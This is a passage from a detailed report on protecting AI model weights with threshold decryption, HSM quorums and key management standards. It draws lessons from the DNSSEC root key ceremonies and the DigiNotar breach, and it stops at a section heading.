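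For checkpoints, DiSE's main drawback is that holders must take part in wrapping as well as unwrapping. Hourly checkpoints would need a quorum online every hour, which in practice means automated servers. A holder also can't tell from the hash alone whether a machine is saving a new checkpoint or opening an old one. Unless holders record past requests, an intruder on the training machine could reopen its earlier checkpoints while appearing to save new ones.

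Threshold AES leaves the standard cipher unchanged and computes it on a key that stays split. Holders can do the cipher's XOR steps on their own shares without communicating. AES's byte substitution is harder because it requires the holders to exchange data or prepare material in advance, and AES-256 performs it 224 times for each 16-byte block. Even so, an abstract published by NIST (2026) reports a single-round threshold AES-128 computation in under 0.1 seconds, using homomorphic encryption. Threshold AES suits a developer whose systems already wrap keys in an AES format.

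### Why joint decryption stops at the data key

None of these methods is practical for decrypting the weights themselves. A 2 TB checkpoint contains 125 billion AES blocks. Holders who could jointly decrypt a million blocks a second, an optimistic rate for threshold AES, would need about 35 hours to decrypt it. They can instead jointly unwrap the data key, which takes a handful of block operations, and the serving machine then uses that key to decrypt the weights at full hardware speed.

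Decrypting the weights jointly would add little protection, since the GPUs need the unencrypted weights to run the model. For the same reason, the machine that decrypts the files needs the whole data key. Some threshold schemes can leave their output split among several parties, an option in NIST's call for submissions, but a serving machine would have to join the pieces before using the key.

The developer can still control which machine combines the partial decryptions. If an ordinary coordinating server combines them and forwards the data key, anyone who controls that server can copy the key. Holders can avoid this by checking the serving machine's attestation and encrypting their replies to the public key it contains, so the coordinator only passes on messages it cannot read.

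### The NIST Threshold Call

NIST has no standard for threshold decryption yet. Its January 2026 call for threshold schemes covers signing, decryption, AES and key generation. *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call* (Brandão, 2026) describes the process as "not a competition for selection of a standard". NIST collects specifications, open-source code, performance measurements and patent notes for public analysis, and expects to report on them in about 2027.

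Teams had to present a preview before submitting a full package. The third and last preview round ended on 13 October 2026, by which time NIST (2026) listed 60 entries. Packages were originally due on 19 October, but NIST says it will confirm the deadlines only after that round.

Forty of the 60 entries include a signature scheme, seven include public-key encryption, and three include symmetric ciphers. A developer who needs threshold decryption therefore has far fewer candidates than a cryptocurrency firm that needs threshold signing.

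Boudgoust, del Pino and colleagues' *Amber* (2026), one of the more detailed previews, describes a decryption entry designed to resist quantum computers. The holders exchange three rounds of messages before anyone can combine their results. One version supports up to 1,024 holders and resists an attacker who chooses new targets as the protocol runs, but it cannot identify a holder who causes a failure. A second version supports up to 64 holders and can identify those who cheat. Its main proof covers an attacker who picks targets in advance. Extending the proof to changing targets weakens the guarantee by a factor equal to the number of possible quorums, which is only ten for a 3-of-5 group. The second version therefore looks better for a small group of custodians.

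Amber's ciphertexts are large. *IND-CCA Lattice Threshold KEM under 30 KiB* (Boudgoust, Lapiha and colleagues, 2026) reduced the size to under 30 KiB, from 540 KiB in earlier work by two of Amber's designers. The equivalent part of an elliptic-curve ElGamal ciphertext is about 33 bytes. Amber's larger size would matter for a web connection, but it is negligible beside a 2 TB checkpoint.

Amber's parameters also limit the number of decryptions. *Amber* (Lapiha, 2026) gives a limit of 2²⁵, or about 34 million, for the version that identifies holders who cheat, with a threshold of 32. At one unwrapping a minute, reaching that limit would take more than 60 years. A cluster of 10,000 machines that each made ten requests a day would reach it in under a year, so one request per job would be safer than one per machine.

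In January, Amber also lacked an open-source implementation and a way to generate the key without a trusted dealer, both of which a developer would need. Its designers think existing work on distributed key generation could remove the need for a dealer. They also list two patent families that may cover the scheme.

The other decryption entries take different routes:

- Adamas, like Amber, uses lattice problems, the basis of NIST's main post-quantum encryption standard.
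- THQC splits decryption for HQC, a scheme based on error-correcting codes that NIST selected for standardisation in March 2025. Separately, Giorgi, Laguillaumie and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Round Secure Distributed Decoding and HQC Threshold Decryption*, describe the first dedicated protocol for this task, with a fixed number of communication rounds.
- Holocron performs public-key decryption through homomorphic encryption.
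- Kea, as Borin (2026) explains in *PQarrots*, is built on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves.
- SplitKey divides the work between a user's device and a server. Laud (2026), in *SplitKey*, assumes that the device protects its share poorly, so the server authenticates the user before helping. This could suit one employee and one server, but not a 3-of-5 group.

The symmetric entries differ most importantly in how many dishonest holders they can tolerate, which Brandão distinguishes from the number of parties needed to perform an operation. MiniMPC works with two or more parties and stays secure even if all but one are corrupt, according to NIST's *MPTS 2026* (2026). Maestro, the AES protocol from a team called Symphony, uses exactly three parties and needs two of them to be honest. NIST's *TCPT2* (2026) describes Threshcon, which computes the lightweight cipher Ascon and requires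 that fewer than a third of the parties be corrupt. A Threshcon group would need seven members to withstand two corrupt ones, whereas Shamir's scheme keeps a key secret from two holders in a 3-of-5 group.

NIST requires submitters to prove security against holders who actively break the protocol, but only to argue for security against an attacker who chooses targets while the protocol runs. Submitters need only discuss how they would replace leaked shares. Brandão (2025), in *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call*, adds that a scheme may protect secrecy without guaranteeing availability. So a scheme can meet the requirements and still let one uncooperative holder block a decryption, which could prevent an AI developer from loading its model.

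New schemes can also fail under scrutiny. The slides for TALUS, a threshold signature entry, were revised after the July previews to address an attack that could recover the key in an earlier version of the scheme.

### Stored ciphertext and future attacks

Future attacks threaten encryption more than signing because a developer can replace a broken signature scheme before anyone forges a signature but cannot re-encrypt a stolen file.

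A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could solve the discrete logarithm problem, derive the private key from an ElGamal public key, and unwrap every data key without any holder's help. RSA would fail in the same way. NIST plans to disallow the quantum-vulnerable public-key encryption in its standards by 2035. AES-256 is less vulnerable because the best general quantum attack on it, Grover's algorithm, still needs around 2¹²⁸ steps.

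AI systems have also begun to find weaknesses in cryptographic schemes. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK was one of the nine signature schemes in NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, and its designers withdrew it the next day. NIST's threshold list still includes Kettle, a threshold version of HAWK. PostQuantum.com reported in September that researchers had used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. The HAWK attack is more relevant here because NIST's call requires 3,072 bits for RSA, and because it shows that a scheme can lose much of its strength in days after surviving years of expert review.

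ML-KEM, the post-quantum encryption standard that NIST published in August 2024, is the obvious replacement for ElGamal, but its decryption is hard to split among several holders. To block disguised requests, ML-KEM decrypts a message, encrypts it again and compares the result with the original ciphertext. This requires hashing secret values, so the holders would have to compute the hashes jointly. Amber avoids the problem by moving the comparison to the final combining step, which uses no secrets.

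Hwang, Katsumata and colleagues (2026) write in *Proving Threshold Regev PKE from Adaptive Hint-MLWE* that ordinary threshold encryption is close to mature but post-quantum threshold encryption is not. They give the first security proof for a practical threshold version of Regev encryption, which underlies ML-KEM. As in threshold ElGamal, each holder can answer a decryption request without talking to the others.

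In the meantime, a developer can combine old and new methods by having the machine that wraps a data key derive the wrapping key from two secrets, one protected by threshold ElGamal and the other by an ordinary ML-KEM key inside an HSM. An attacker then has to defeat both. If quantum computers break the ElGamal half, the HSM still keeps outsiders out, but whoever controls the HSM can decrypt without the other holders.

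A simpler design needs no threshold decryption. Each holder has their own ML-KEM key pair. The training machine splits every data key with Shamir's scheme, encrypts each share to one holder, and stores the encrypted shares beside the files. To open a checkpoint, k holders decrypt their shares and send them to the serving machine, which rebuilds the data key. Threshold decryption also leaves the whole data key on that machine, so this design exposes nothing more. For five holders, the encrypted shares take roughly 8 KB per checkpoint. The main drawback is that when a holder leaves, someone must split and encrypt every data key again for the new group. With threshold ElGamal, the group can instead issue new shares and keep the same public key.

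| Method | Holders needed to wrap a data key | Communication to unwrap it | Designed to resist quantum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold ElGamal | None | One reply per holder | No |
| Amber | None | Three rounds among holders | Yes |
| DiSE, using AES | k | One reply per holder | Yes |
| Threshold AES | A quorum | Depends on the protocol | Yes, with AES-256 and a suitable protocol |
| Shares encrypted to each holder with ML-KEM | None | One reply per holder | Yes |

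With any of these methods, a developer can take the easy precaution of storing the wrapped data keys separately from the encrypted files. A thief who copies only the files would then have to break AES-256 to read them, even if the public-key wrapping is later broken.

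## How do hardware modules and key management standards enforce two-person control?

Organisations that require two people to use a valuable key mostly rely on hardware and written procedures, not threshold decryption. The standards they follow describe two separate protections. Dual control requires two or more people to act together to perform an operation. Split knowledge requires that each person hold only a key component that reveals nothing about the whole key.

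### One protection without the other

Suppose a developer prints the four-bit key 1011 on paper and puts it in a safe with two combination locks. Alice knows one combination and Bob the other, so neither can open the safe alone. This is dual control without split knowledge, because both see the key the first time they open the safe, and from then on either can use it alone.

Suppose Alice and Bob hold the two XOR shares of a key, 0110 and 1101. Each types their share into an HSM, which combines them. Neither learns the key, so this is split knowledge. But if the HSM then accepts unwrapping requests from any logged-in administrator, one person can decrypt a checkpoint, so there is no dual control over the key's use.

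In the payment card industry, the PCI Security Standards Council's glossary entry *dual control* requires participants to divide knowledge of a key among themselves when they generate, carry, load, store or retrieve it manually. Having two people watch each other at the safe would not by itself satisfy this rule.

Definitions of split knowledge also vary in strictness, and NIST's *split knowledge* lists three. One, from a US government glossary for national security systems, requires only that no person or team know all of the data, so cutting a key's digits in half would satisfy it. The definition from NIST's key management guidance requires that if k shares are needed to reconstruct the key, any k − 1 of them reveal nothing about it except possibly its length, which rules out cutting the key in half.

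### What the standards require

NIST's main guidance on keys is Special Publication 800-57, *Recommendation for Key Management*. The current edition of its general part is Revision 5 (Barker, 2020). A draft of Revision 6 (Barker and Barker, 2025) was open for comment until February 2026. Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?* advises organisations to follow Revision 5 until NIST finishes Revision 6. The guidance is for US federal agencies, except for their national security systems, and private companies can adopt it voluntarily.

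The draft makes splitting a key optional. An organisation that moves a key by hand can encrypt it, split it into shares, or protect it physically, for example with a trusted courier. It can protect a stored key with encryption, a validated cryptographic module, or a safe.

Barker and Barker require organisations that choose split knowledge to keep the key only as shares whenever it is outside a validated module, and to send each share separately to its recipient. They do not accept joining two 64-bit pieces to make a 128-bit key. A machine that rebuilds a checkpoint's key from shares must therefore do so inside a validated module. Software on a general-purpose computer can qualify as such a module at the lowest of the four security levels, so special hardware is not always necessary.

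Revision 5's definition of split knowledge lets holders either combine their shares or use each share in a separate cryptographic operation. The draft describes only combining shares to establish a key. If NIST keeps the draft's wording, a developer who uses threshold decryption, in which holders never combine their shares, may struggle to claim that the system uses split knowledge.

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, including HSMs. At Level 3, as Barker and Barker summarise it, secret keys must enter and leave the module encrypted, over a trusted channel, or by split knowledge, so a module can comply without using split knowledge. Level 3 also requires the module to check each operator's identity, not just their role as at Level 2. A quorum needs the identity check because a module that checks only roles can't distinguish two security officers from one who logs in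 twice.

Neither document requires two people to approve the use of a key once it is inside the module. Control AC-3(2) in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised people to approve whatever commands or actions the organisation lists. A developer could list "unwrap a checkpoint's data key", or leave it off and still comply. NIST's standard sets of controls for federal systems do not include AC-3(2), even for high-impact systems, so an organisation has to choose to adopt it. The control's guidance suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and warns about delays when public safety needs an immediate response.

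An approval offers little protection if the approver doesn't understand the request. NIST's *dual authorization* requires that each of the two people be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. Someone who sees only a request to decrypt 32 bytes can't do that, so the approval screen would have to show which model the key decrypts, which machine will receive the key, and why.

The related control *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* (myctrl.tools) requires two qualified people to approve and implement changes to components an organisation selects, which can include the approval system itself. If a developer applies AC-3(2) to decryption but omits this control, one engineer may be able to switch off the quorum. Both controls are generic, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists dual authorization among its measures for critical operations on the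 most sensitive AI models.

The payment card rules come closest to making a cryptographic split compulsory. PCI DSS, which applies to organisations that handle card data, requires both split knowledge and dual control whenever staff handle unencrypted keys by hand, a rule reproduced in WithPCI's *3.7.6 Split knowledge and dual control for manual key management operations*. Instead of cutting a key in two, staff must either generate components with an approved random number generator inside a secure device or follow the ISO/IEC secret sharing standard or an equivalent.

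The accompanying advice covers a mistake that is possible in any k-of-n scheme. Suppose a 2-of-3 scheme has shares A, B and C, and a custodian gives up share A when changing jobs. If the organisation later assigns share B to the same person, they may know two shares and be able to rebuild the key alone. A developer therefore needs a record of everyone who has ever held each share.

PCI DSS is less strict about storage. According to WithPCI, an organisation can store a key encrypted under another key of at least equal strength, inside a secure device, or as at least two full-length components or shares. An automated key management service that uses HSMs can comply without splitting the key.

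The PCI PIN standard protects the PINs that customers enter at cash machines and tills. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Security Requirements and Testing Procedures* (2021) applies to the institutions that process those transactions and to their agents, and the card brands enforce it. Visa, for example, required all new assessments to use this version from October 2021, according to its *Updates to PCI PIN Security Requirements*.

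Securitm's copy of the *PIN Security Requirements* requires components of the same key to travel by different channels, such as two courier companies. Sending them on different days with the same courier is not enough. An organisation can also ship an HSM with whole keys already inside if the device requires dual control to operate and whatever activates it travels separately. In this arrangement, the device enforces dual control and nobody holds a key component. The requirements also call for dual control to authorise any session that uses a key-loading device to load unencrypted keys.

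| Rule | Written for | When it involves two people | Must the key be split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-57 | US federal agencies | When an organisation chooses split knowledge | No |
| FIPS 140-3, Level 3 | Makers of cryptographic modules | When keys enter or leave by split knowledge | No |
| AC-3(2) | Organisations that select it | For any action the organisation lists | No |
| PCI DSS 3.7.6 | Organisations that handle card data | When staff handle unencrypted keys by hand | Yes |
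| PCI PIN | Processors of PIN transactions | When loading keys or activating a pre-loaded HSM | Yes for keys handled by hand, no for a pre-loaded HSM |

### How an HSM quorum works

Smart cards are the traditional way to give several people control of an HSM. Entrust's nShield modules use an administrator card set, which under a 3-of-5 rule works roughly as follows:

1. During setup, the module generates a master key and an administrator secret. It splits the secret with Shamir's scheme and writes one share to each of five cards.
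2. To perform an administrative task, three holders insert their cards in turn and enter their passphrases.
3. The module rebuilds the secret internally and allows the task.

A separate operator card set, with its own threshold, can protect the keys that applications use. Applications then cannot use those keys until enough operators present their cards. The owner can configure the set so that a key unloads when someone removes the last card or stays loaded afterwards.

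The quorum therefore usually controls when a key becomes available, not each use of it. If three operators load a key-encryption key at 9 a.m., an intruder on the connected server can send the HSM a hundred wrapped data keys at 10 a.m., and the module will unwrap them all without further operator approval.

A rule attached to an individual key can narrow this gap. Thales' *Per-Key Authorization API* describes such a rule for Luna HSMs. Even after logging in, an application must supply a key's own password before using that key. The authorisation applies to one key in one session and lasts until someone revokes it or the session ends. The module can't demand the password again after a set time or number of uses, and a quorum of physical tokens can't serve as the password. To involve a second person, the developer can require a quorum for the login and give the key's password to someone outside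 that quorum.

The strength of the password check depends on the type of key. For an "unassigned" key, the module compares a hash of the password with a stored value, and an administrator called the Crypto Officer can reset the password without knowing the old one. For an "assigned" key, the module also uses the password in encrypting key material, and the Crypto Officer can't reset it. Older applications get no extra protection because Thales' software, to keep them working, automatically supplies the same password, "Luna", for every key.

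Backup creates another way to reach the keys. An nShield owner can copy the encrypted key files to a new server and use a quorum of administrator cards to load the master key into a second module. Luna modules copy keys directly to each other if they share a domain secret, which the owner can split among several tokens. Microsoft's Managed HSM, a cloud service, requires the customer to supply at least three public keys. It uses them to encrypt a recovery file that a chosen quorum of the matching private keys can open.

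Anyone who can assemble the backup quorum may be able to create a second working module outside the monitored data centre. If opening a checkpoint takes three operators but restoring a backup takes only two administrators, an attacker will target the administrators. The backup threshold should be at least as high as the threshold for using the key, and the two groups should not overlap so much that the same few people can meet both thresholds.

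### HashiCorp Vault and the cost of convenience

HashiCorp Vault, a widely used program for storing passwords and keys, starts in a "sealed" state in which it can't decrypt its own storage. An unseal key decrypts a root key, which decrypts the keys that protect the stored data. By default, Vault splits the unseal key into five shares with Shamir's scheme and needs three to rebuild it. Holders can enter their shares from different computers.

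After Vault rebuilds the unseal key, it keeps what it needs to decrypt its data in memory until someone seals it or the program stops. Suppose a developer uses Vault to wrap data keys, and three people unseal it after a restart. The next day, an administrator can edit the access policy, as the attacker did in the earlier AWS example, and decrypt a checkpoint alone. Splitting the unseal key into shares protects data on a stolen disk or backup, but not on a running server. Vault's commercial edition has a feature called control groups that requires further approvals for individual requests, but the server enforces those approvals by policy.

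Vault also has the dealer problem, because it normally prints all five shares on the screen of the operator who initialises it. The operator can avoid this by supplying each holder's public key, which Vault uses to encrypt that holder's share before displaying it.

Human unsealing is inconvenient because every server in a cluster needs it after a restart, even after a crash at night. With auto-unseal, Vault uses a cloud key management service or an HSM to decrypt the root key at startup. No one has to be present, but any identity with permission to call "decrypt" on that cloud key can now do what previously took three people. An attacker who also has a copy of Vault's storage can decrypt everything in it.

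Auto-unseal still produces shares, called recovery keys, which can mislead an auditor. A quorum of them can authorise certain administrative operations, such as creating a new login token with unrestricted access. They can't decrypt the root key, so if someone permanently deletes the cloud key, even all five holders can't recover the data.

### Approval in the cloud

Cloud services differ in where they count quorum approvals. In AWS's CloudHSM, each approver registers a public key with the HSM. The requester gets a token from the HSM, collects the approvers' signatures on it, and sends it back. The HSM checks the signatures itself, so taking over an ordinary cloud account is not enough to forge an approval.

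AWS's multi-party approval service works at the account level. Approvers sign in through their company's identity system, review a request on a web page and accept or reject it, and the service counts the votes. Changes to an active approval team also need the team's approval, which stops a lone administrator from lowering the threshold. But someone who controls the identity system may be able to reset several approvers' logins and vote as each of them. The service also covers only operations that AWS has connected to it.

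A customer can instead make the cloud provider one of the parties. Barker and Barker recommend HSMs that support double key encryption, which uses the same nested envelope, with the customer and the provider in place of Alice and Bob.

### Policy quorum or cryptographic quorum?

A policy quorum relies on a device to count approvals, while a cryptographic quorum relies on secret sharing or threshold decryption. Card sets and Vault combine the two. The shares protect the key while the system is locked, but once it is unlocked, a single device or program has everything it needs to use the key.

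Requiring more approvers doesn't help if an attacker can exploit a flaw in the device that counts the approvals. In 2019, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of the security company Ledger demonstrated such a flaw in a commercial HSM. They used bugs in how it processed commands to run their own code without logging in and extract all its secrets. They also found a way to install altered firmware that would keep the attacker's access.

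With threshold decryption across five separate devices, the same attack on one of them yields only one share. But the extra mathematics can introduce new bugs. In 2021, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw in a threshold signature library from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and in many programs based on it. The library did not properly check the numbers that identify holders. In the earlier example with f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11, a holder who registers as number 11 receives f(11) = 40 ≡ 7, which is the key itself, and can use it without the other holders.

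Even the simpler task of rebuilding a key from its shares can leak information about them. In 2023, HashiCorp fixed Vault's implementation of Shamir's scheme because its running time depended on secret values. An attacker on the same machine who observed many unsealings could have narrowed the search for the shares.

| Event | Policy quorum in one HSM | Shamir shares, rebuilt on one machine | Threshold decryption on separate devices |
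|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker extracts everything from one device | Gets the key | Gets one share, or the key if the device is rebuilding it | Gets one share |
| Administrator changes the approval rule | Can use the key, unless the change needs a quorum | Still lacks the shares | Still lacks the shares |
| Approver leaves | Owner removes a login | Group needs new shares | Group needs new shares |
| All devices have the same software flaw | Attacker may get the key | Attacker may get the key | Attacker may get the key |
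| Auditor asks which checkpoint was opened | One device has the log | The rebuilding machine has the log | Each device has its own log |

The reasons to use a policy quorum are mainly practical. HSMs already support it, and independent laboratories test them against FIPS 140-3. Approvers can review each request if the owner builds a suitable screen. The key can stay in hardware throughout, and an approver who loses a login doesn't endanger access to the weights.

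A cryptographic quorum is more valuable when the participants don't trust any single administrator, manufacturer or cloud company. But one attack may compromise all five devices if they have the same firmware and remote administrator, just as it may compromise shares kept at a single cloud provider. Holders can also copy plain shares without anyone noticing, while an HSM can block export of the key.

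For weights worth a serious attack, a developer can put each threshold share in a different holder's HSM, ideally with each HSM from a different manufacturer. A holder's part of threshold ElGamal decryption is the same calculation as a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which many HSMs already perform. But some HSMs return only a hash of the result, and the serving machine can't combine hashes. The developer would therefore have to test each HSM model before relying on it.

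## What do the DNSSEC root and certificate authority key ceremonies show?

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure for creating or using a high-value key. The best-known example protects the root of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses of machines. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS so that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain: the root's signature authenticates the key of .com, and .com's signature authenticates the key of example.com. Every resolver that checks signatures starts from the same public key, the root's key signing key (KSK). A thief with the matching private key could forge answers for any name. If the operator lost the private key and resolvers didn't receive a replacement public key in time,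 those resolvers would stop finding any names.

The KSK signs only the root's short list of public keys. That list includes the zone signing key, which signs the root's records every day. Different organisations operate the two keys (CircleID, 2023). The KSK belongs to Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. PTI runs the root under the older name IANA. The company Verisign operates the zone signing key. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone who helps control one key from helping control the other.

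### One ceremony, step by step

PTI keeps copies of the KSK in HSMs at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has a ceremony room with a locked safe room inside it. One safe contains the HSMs, and a second contains safe deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate the HSMs.

Seven "crypto officers" at each site hold the keys to the boxes. They are volunteers from the internet's technical community with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, and nobody can serve at both sites. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes a signing ceremony that runs roughly as follows:

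1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness, both trained staff, enter the safe room together. Neither can enter alone.
2. One staff member opens the equipment safe, and another opens the safe with the cards. Nobody may know both combinations.
3. Each crypto officer unlocks a box with their own key while the administrator turns a second key. The officer takes out a smart card in a sealed bag that would show tampering.
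4. Three officers insert their cards into the HSM one at a time and enter a PIN. The computer that sends it commands has no network connection.
5. The administrator loads Verisign's signing request from removable media. A Verisign representative can read out the request's hash, a short fingerprint, so that everyone present can check it. Alternatively, the software can check a link to Verisign's previous request.
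6. The HSM signs the request, and the administrator copies the result to removable media.
7. The officers deactivate the HSM, and everyone watches the equipment go back into sealed bags and safes.

PTI prefers to deactivate the HSM with cards that the officers did not use to activate it, which also tests more of the cards.

One ceremony normally covers three months. PTI divides each quarter into nine slots of about ten days, and the HSM signs a separate list of keys for each slot. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so it overlaps with the next. Verisign can then publish the root for the whole quarter without contacting PTI again.

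Anyone can check much of this afterwards. For the August 2026 ceremony in El Segundo, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the planned script, the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the HSM's log and the signing computer's operating system. IANA scheduled four hours, but the time stamps on the signing logs span 16 minutes. Most of a ceremony is therefore spent fetching, checking and putting away equipment.

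An independent accounting firm also audits the operation every year. IANA (2026) reports that the audit for the year to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without an exception. A clean audit is good evidence that staff followed their own controls, but the audit doesn't test whether those controls would stop a capable attacker.

### The quorum for use and the quorum for recovery

PTI's practice statement confirms separate thresholds for using the key (three of seven) and recovering it from backup (five of seven). The table lists who controls each barrier.

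| Task | Who must take part |
|---|---|
| Enter the safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness |
| Open the equipment safe | One of two people who know its combination |
| Open the safe with the cards | One of two other people who know its combination |
| Activate the HSM | Three of the site's seven crypto officers |
| Rebuild the key that encrypts the backups | Five of seven recovery key share holders |

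Using the KSK therefore takes at least seven people in four roles. IANA's 2022 staffing list has nine positions, adding a second witness and a system administrator.

The KSK leaves an HSM only as an encrypted backup. A storage master key encrypts the backups, and another seven volunteers each keep a share of that key on a smart card, in a bank's safe deposit box or somewhere similar. They must prove once a year that they still have their shares. Five shares can rebuild the master key, but they are useless without the encrypted backup, which is kept in PTI's equipment safe. Getting to the backup requires an administrator, a witness and someone with the combination. Recovery therefore needs eight people, one more than the ordinary route, so an attacker gains nothing by targeting the backup instead.

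PTI chose these combinations so that, if 5% of trusted people were dishonest, the chance of a full set of colluders would be below one in a million. The card quorum provides only part of that protection, since the chance that three or more of seven officers are dishonest is about 1 in 270 at that rate. Colluders would also need a dishonest person in each of the four staff posts. With two people in each post, this lowers the chance to about 1 in 3 million. The estimate assumes that people become dishonest independently, so it does not account for a bribe or threat aimed at the whole group.

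### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff found they couldn't open one of the safes. Part of the lock would not retract, according to a press account reproduced in Schneier's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020). Some participants had already flown in. IANA announced the fault in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), scheduled a repair for 14 February, and named the Culpeper site as a fallback.

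The repair took longer than planned. On 15 February, the head of IANA announced that workers had opened the safe and were fitting a new lock (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*). The ceremony began that night, about three days late. The delay did not affect internet users because Verisign did not need the new signatures until 1 April.

The pandemic was a harder test because it affected both sites and most of the officers at once. Some officers withdrew from the April 2020 ceremony, and others could not get flights. At the end of March, Davies (2020) wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that IANA did not have high confidence of meeting its normal quorums. The last resort was to stop signing the root and ask resolver operators everywhere to switch off validation. Without a ceremony or that step, validation would have failed from July, according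 to the plan quoted by Domain Incite, a domain industry news site.

Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes how four officers sent their box keys to IANA and staff stood in for them. IANA had also considered drilling the boxes open. It moved the ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo, nearer its staff, and streamed it online. The Register (2020) reported that nobody knew when a normal ceremony would be possible, so the HSM signed enough key lists for nine months instead of three. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that IANA again signed nine months of key lists in February 2021 and held no further ceremony until October.

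This kept the root running but made the quorum somewhat less independent. The HSM still received three valid cards, but employees of one organisation controlled all of them. An HSM can count cards and PINs but cannot verify that the right people are presenting them. When IANA first raised the idea, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using credentials without their holders "will shatter confidence" in the community representatives. The public script and video reduced the risk of secret misuse because outsiders could see what staff did with the cards. However, outsiders could not have physically stopped misuse, whereas an officer can do so by refusing to hand over a card.

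Signing ahead also creates a risk, because someone who stole Verisign's zone keys along with nine months of signatures could forge root data until the last signature expired. PTI's current rules normally forbid signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. PTI can make them in an emergency, but must keep the later ones in its own secure storage and release them to Verisign gradually.

### Changing the root key

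To replace the KSK, PTI has to get a new public key into resolvers across the internet before the old key stops signing. Many resolvers trust the new key automatically once they have observed it in the root zone for 30 days. Others need a software update or an administrator to edit a file.

PTI planned its first replacement of the root key for 11 October 2017. Shortly beforehand, 6 to 8 percent of the resolvers that reported their settings still trusted only the old key. CircleID (2017) explained that these resolvers would have failed to find any domain name after the change. The plan allowed for a delay and nobody suspected that the key had been stolen, so ICANN postponed the switch. It took place on 11 October 2018 and caused only minor disruption.

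PTI's policy is to replace the key as required or after five years, but each of the first two keys was used for about eight. ICANN attributes the second delay to the pandemic and then to an HSM upgrade. IANA had already generated a replacement in April 2023 and copied it to the second site, but because of the upgrade it had to generate another, KSK-2024, a year later. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) set out a standby period of nearly two years, from January 2025, in which resolvers could add the new key as a trust anchor. By July 2026, more than 95 percent of reporting resolvers had done so.

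At IANA's August 2026 ceremony, the HSM signed one set of key lists for going ahead with the switch, another for reversing it, and a third for extending the existing arrangement. Verisign could therefore have changed course without waiting for a new quorum.

The switch took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the switch had finished as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. The German newsletter Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outage but two isolated ones. An administrator reported that mail servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed domains, so email piled up. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware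 contained only the old key. PTI plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and delete it that April.

An emergency would leave much less time. PTI says it can generate and publish an interim key within 48 hours, and resolver operators would then get at least 30 days to install it. This is why PTI holds each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers. If PTI discovered on the day of the ceremony that the KSK was lost, the existing signatures would last long enough for it to be replaced. Those signatures would not help against theft, because the thief could forge signatures for any resolver that still trusted the old key.

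### Certificate authorities and DigiNotar

Web browsers rely on a similar chain. A certificate authority signs certificates that link websites to their public keys, and browsers come with a list of authorities to trust. An authority typically keeps its root key offline and uses it to certify intermediate keys, which sign the websites' certificates.

The CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets minimum rules in its Baseline Requirements. To create a root key, an authority must write and follow a script in a physically secure place, under multi-person control and split knowledge. A qualified auditor must watch, or the authority must record the whole process on video, and the auditor must report on whether the authority followed the script. Backing up or restoring the key requires at least dual control. Each time the root key signs a certificate, an authorised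 person must deliberately give the command, so no automated system can use the key.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, reported issuing six certificates from its root keys on 3 September 2020. One was for a new root, four were for intermediates, and the sixth used an existing root to certify the new one. The intermediate keys can then sign certificates for millions of websites without a person approving each one.

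An attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, shows the danger in that automated layer. In July 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one that let its holder impersonate Google's websites. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in HSMs, which staff activated with smart cards. The security company Fox-IT found that the intruder had gained administrator access to the servers that sent requests to the HSMs. Once a key was active, the HSM signed any request from those servers, so the intruder didn't have to extract a key or steal a card. DigiNotar had also put all the certificate servers in one Windows domain, so a single administrator login could reach them all.

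DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the one for Google and did not warn the public. Browser makers stopped trusting the company's certificates after the Google certificate came to light in late August, and DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. With a tamper-proof record of every signature, kept outside the certificate servers, DigiNotar would have known which certificates to revoke.

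The DNSSEC root is vulnerable in a similar way. Verisign's system signs the root's records semi-automatically each day, so an intruder who could insert a false record into that system might get it signed without opening a safe. The ceremony protects the KSK and the list of keys that the KSK signs, but other controls have to protect the daily records.

### Which practices suit model weights

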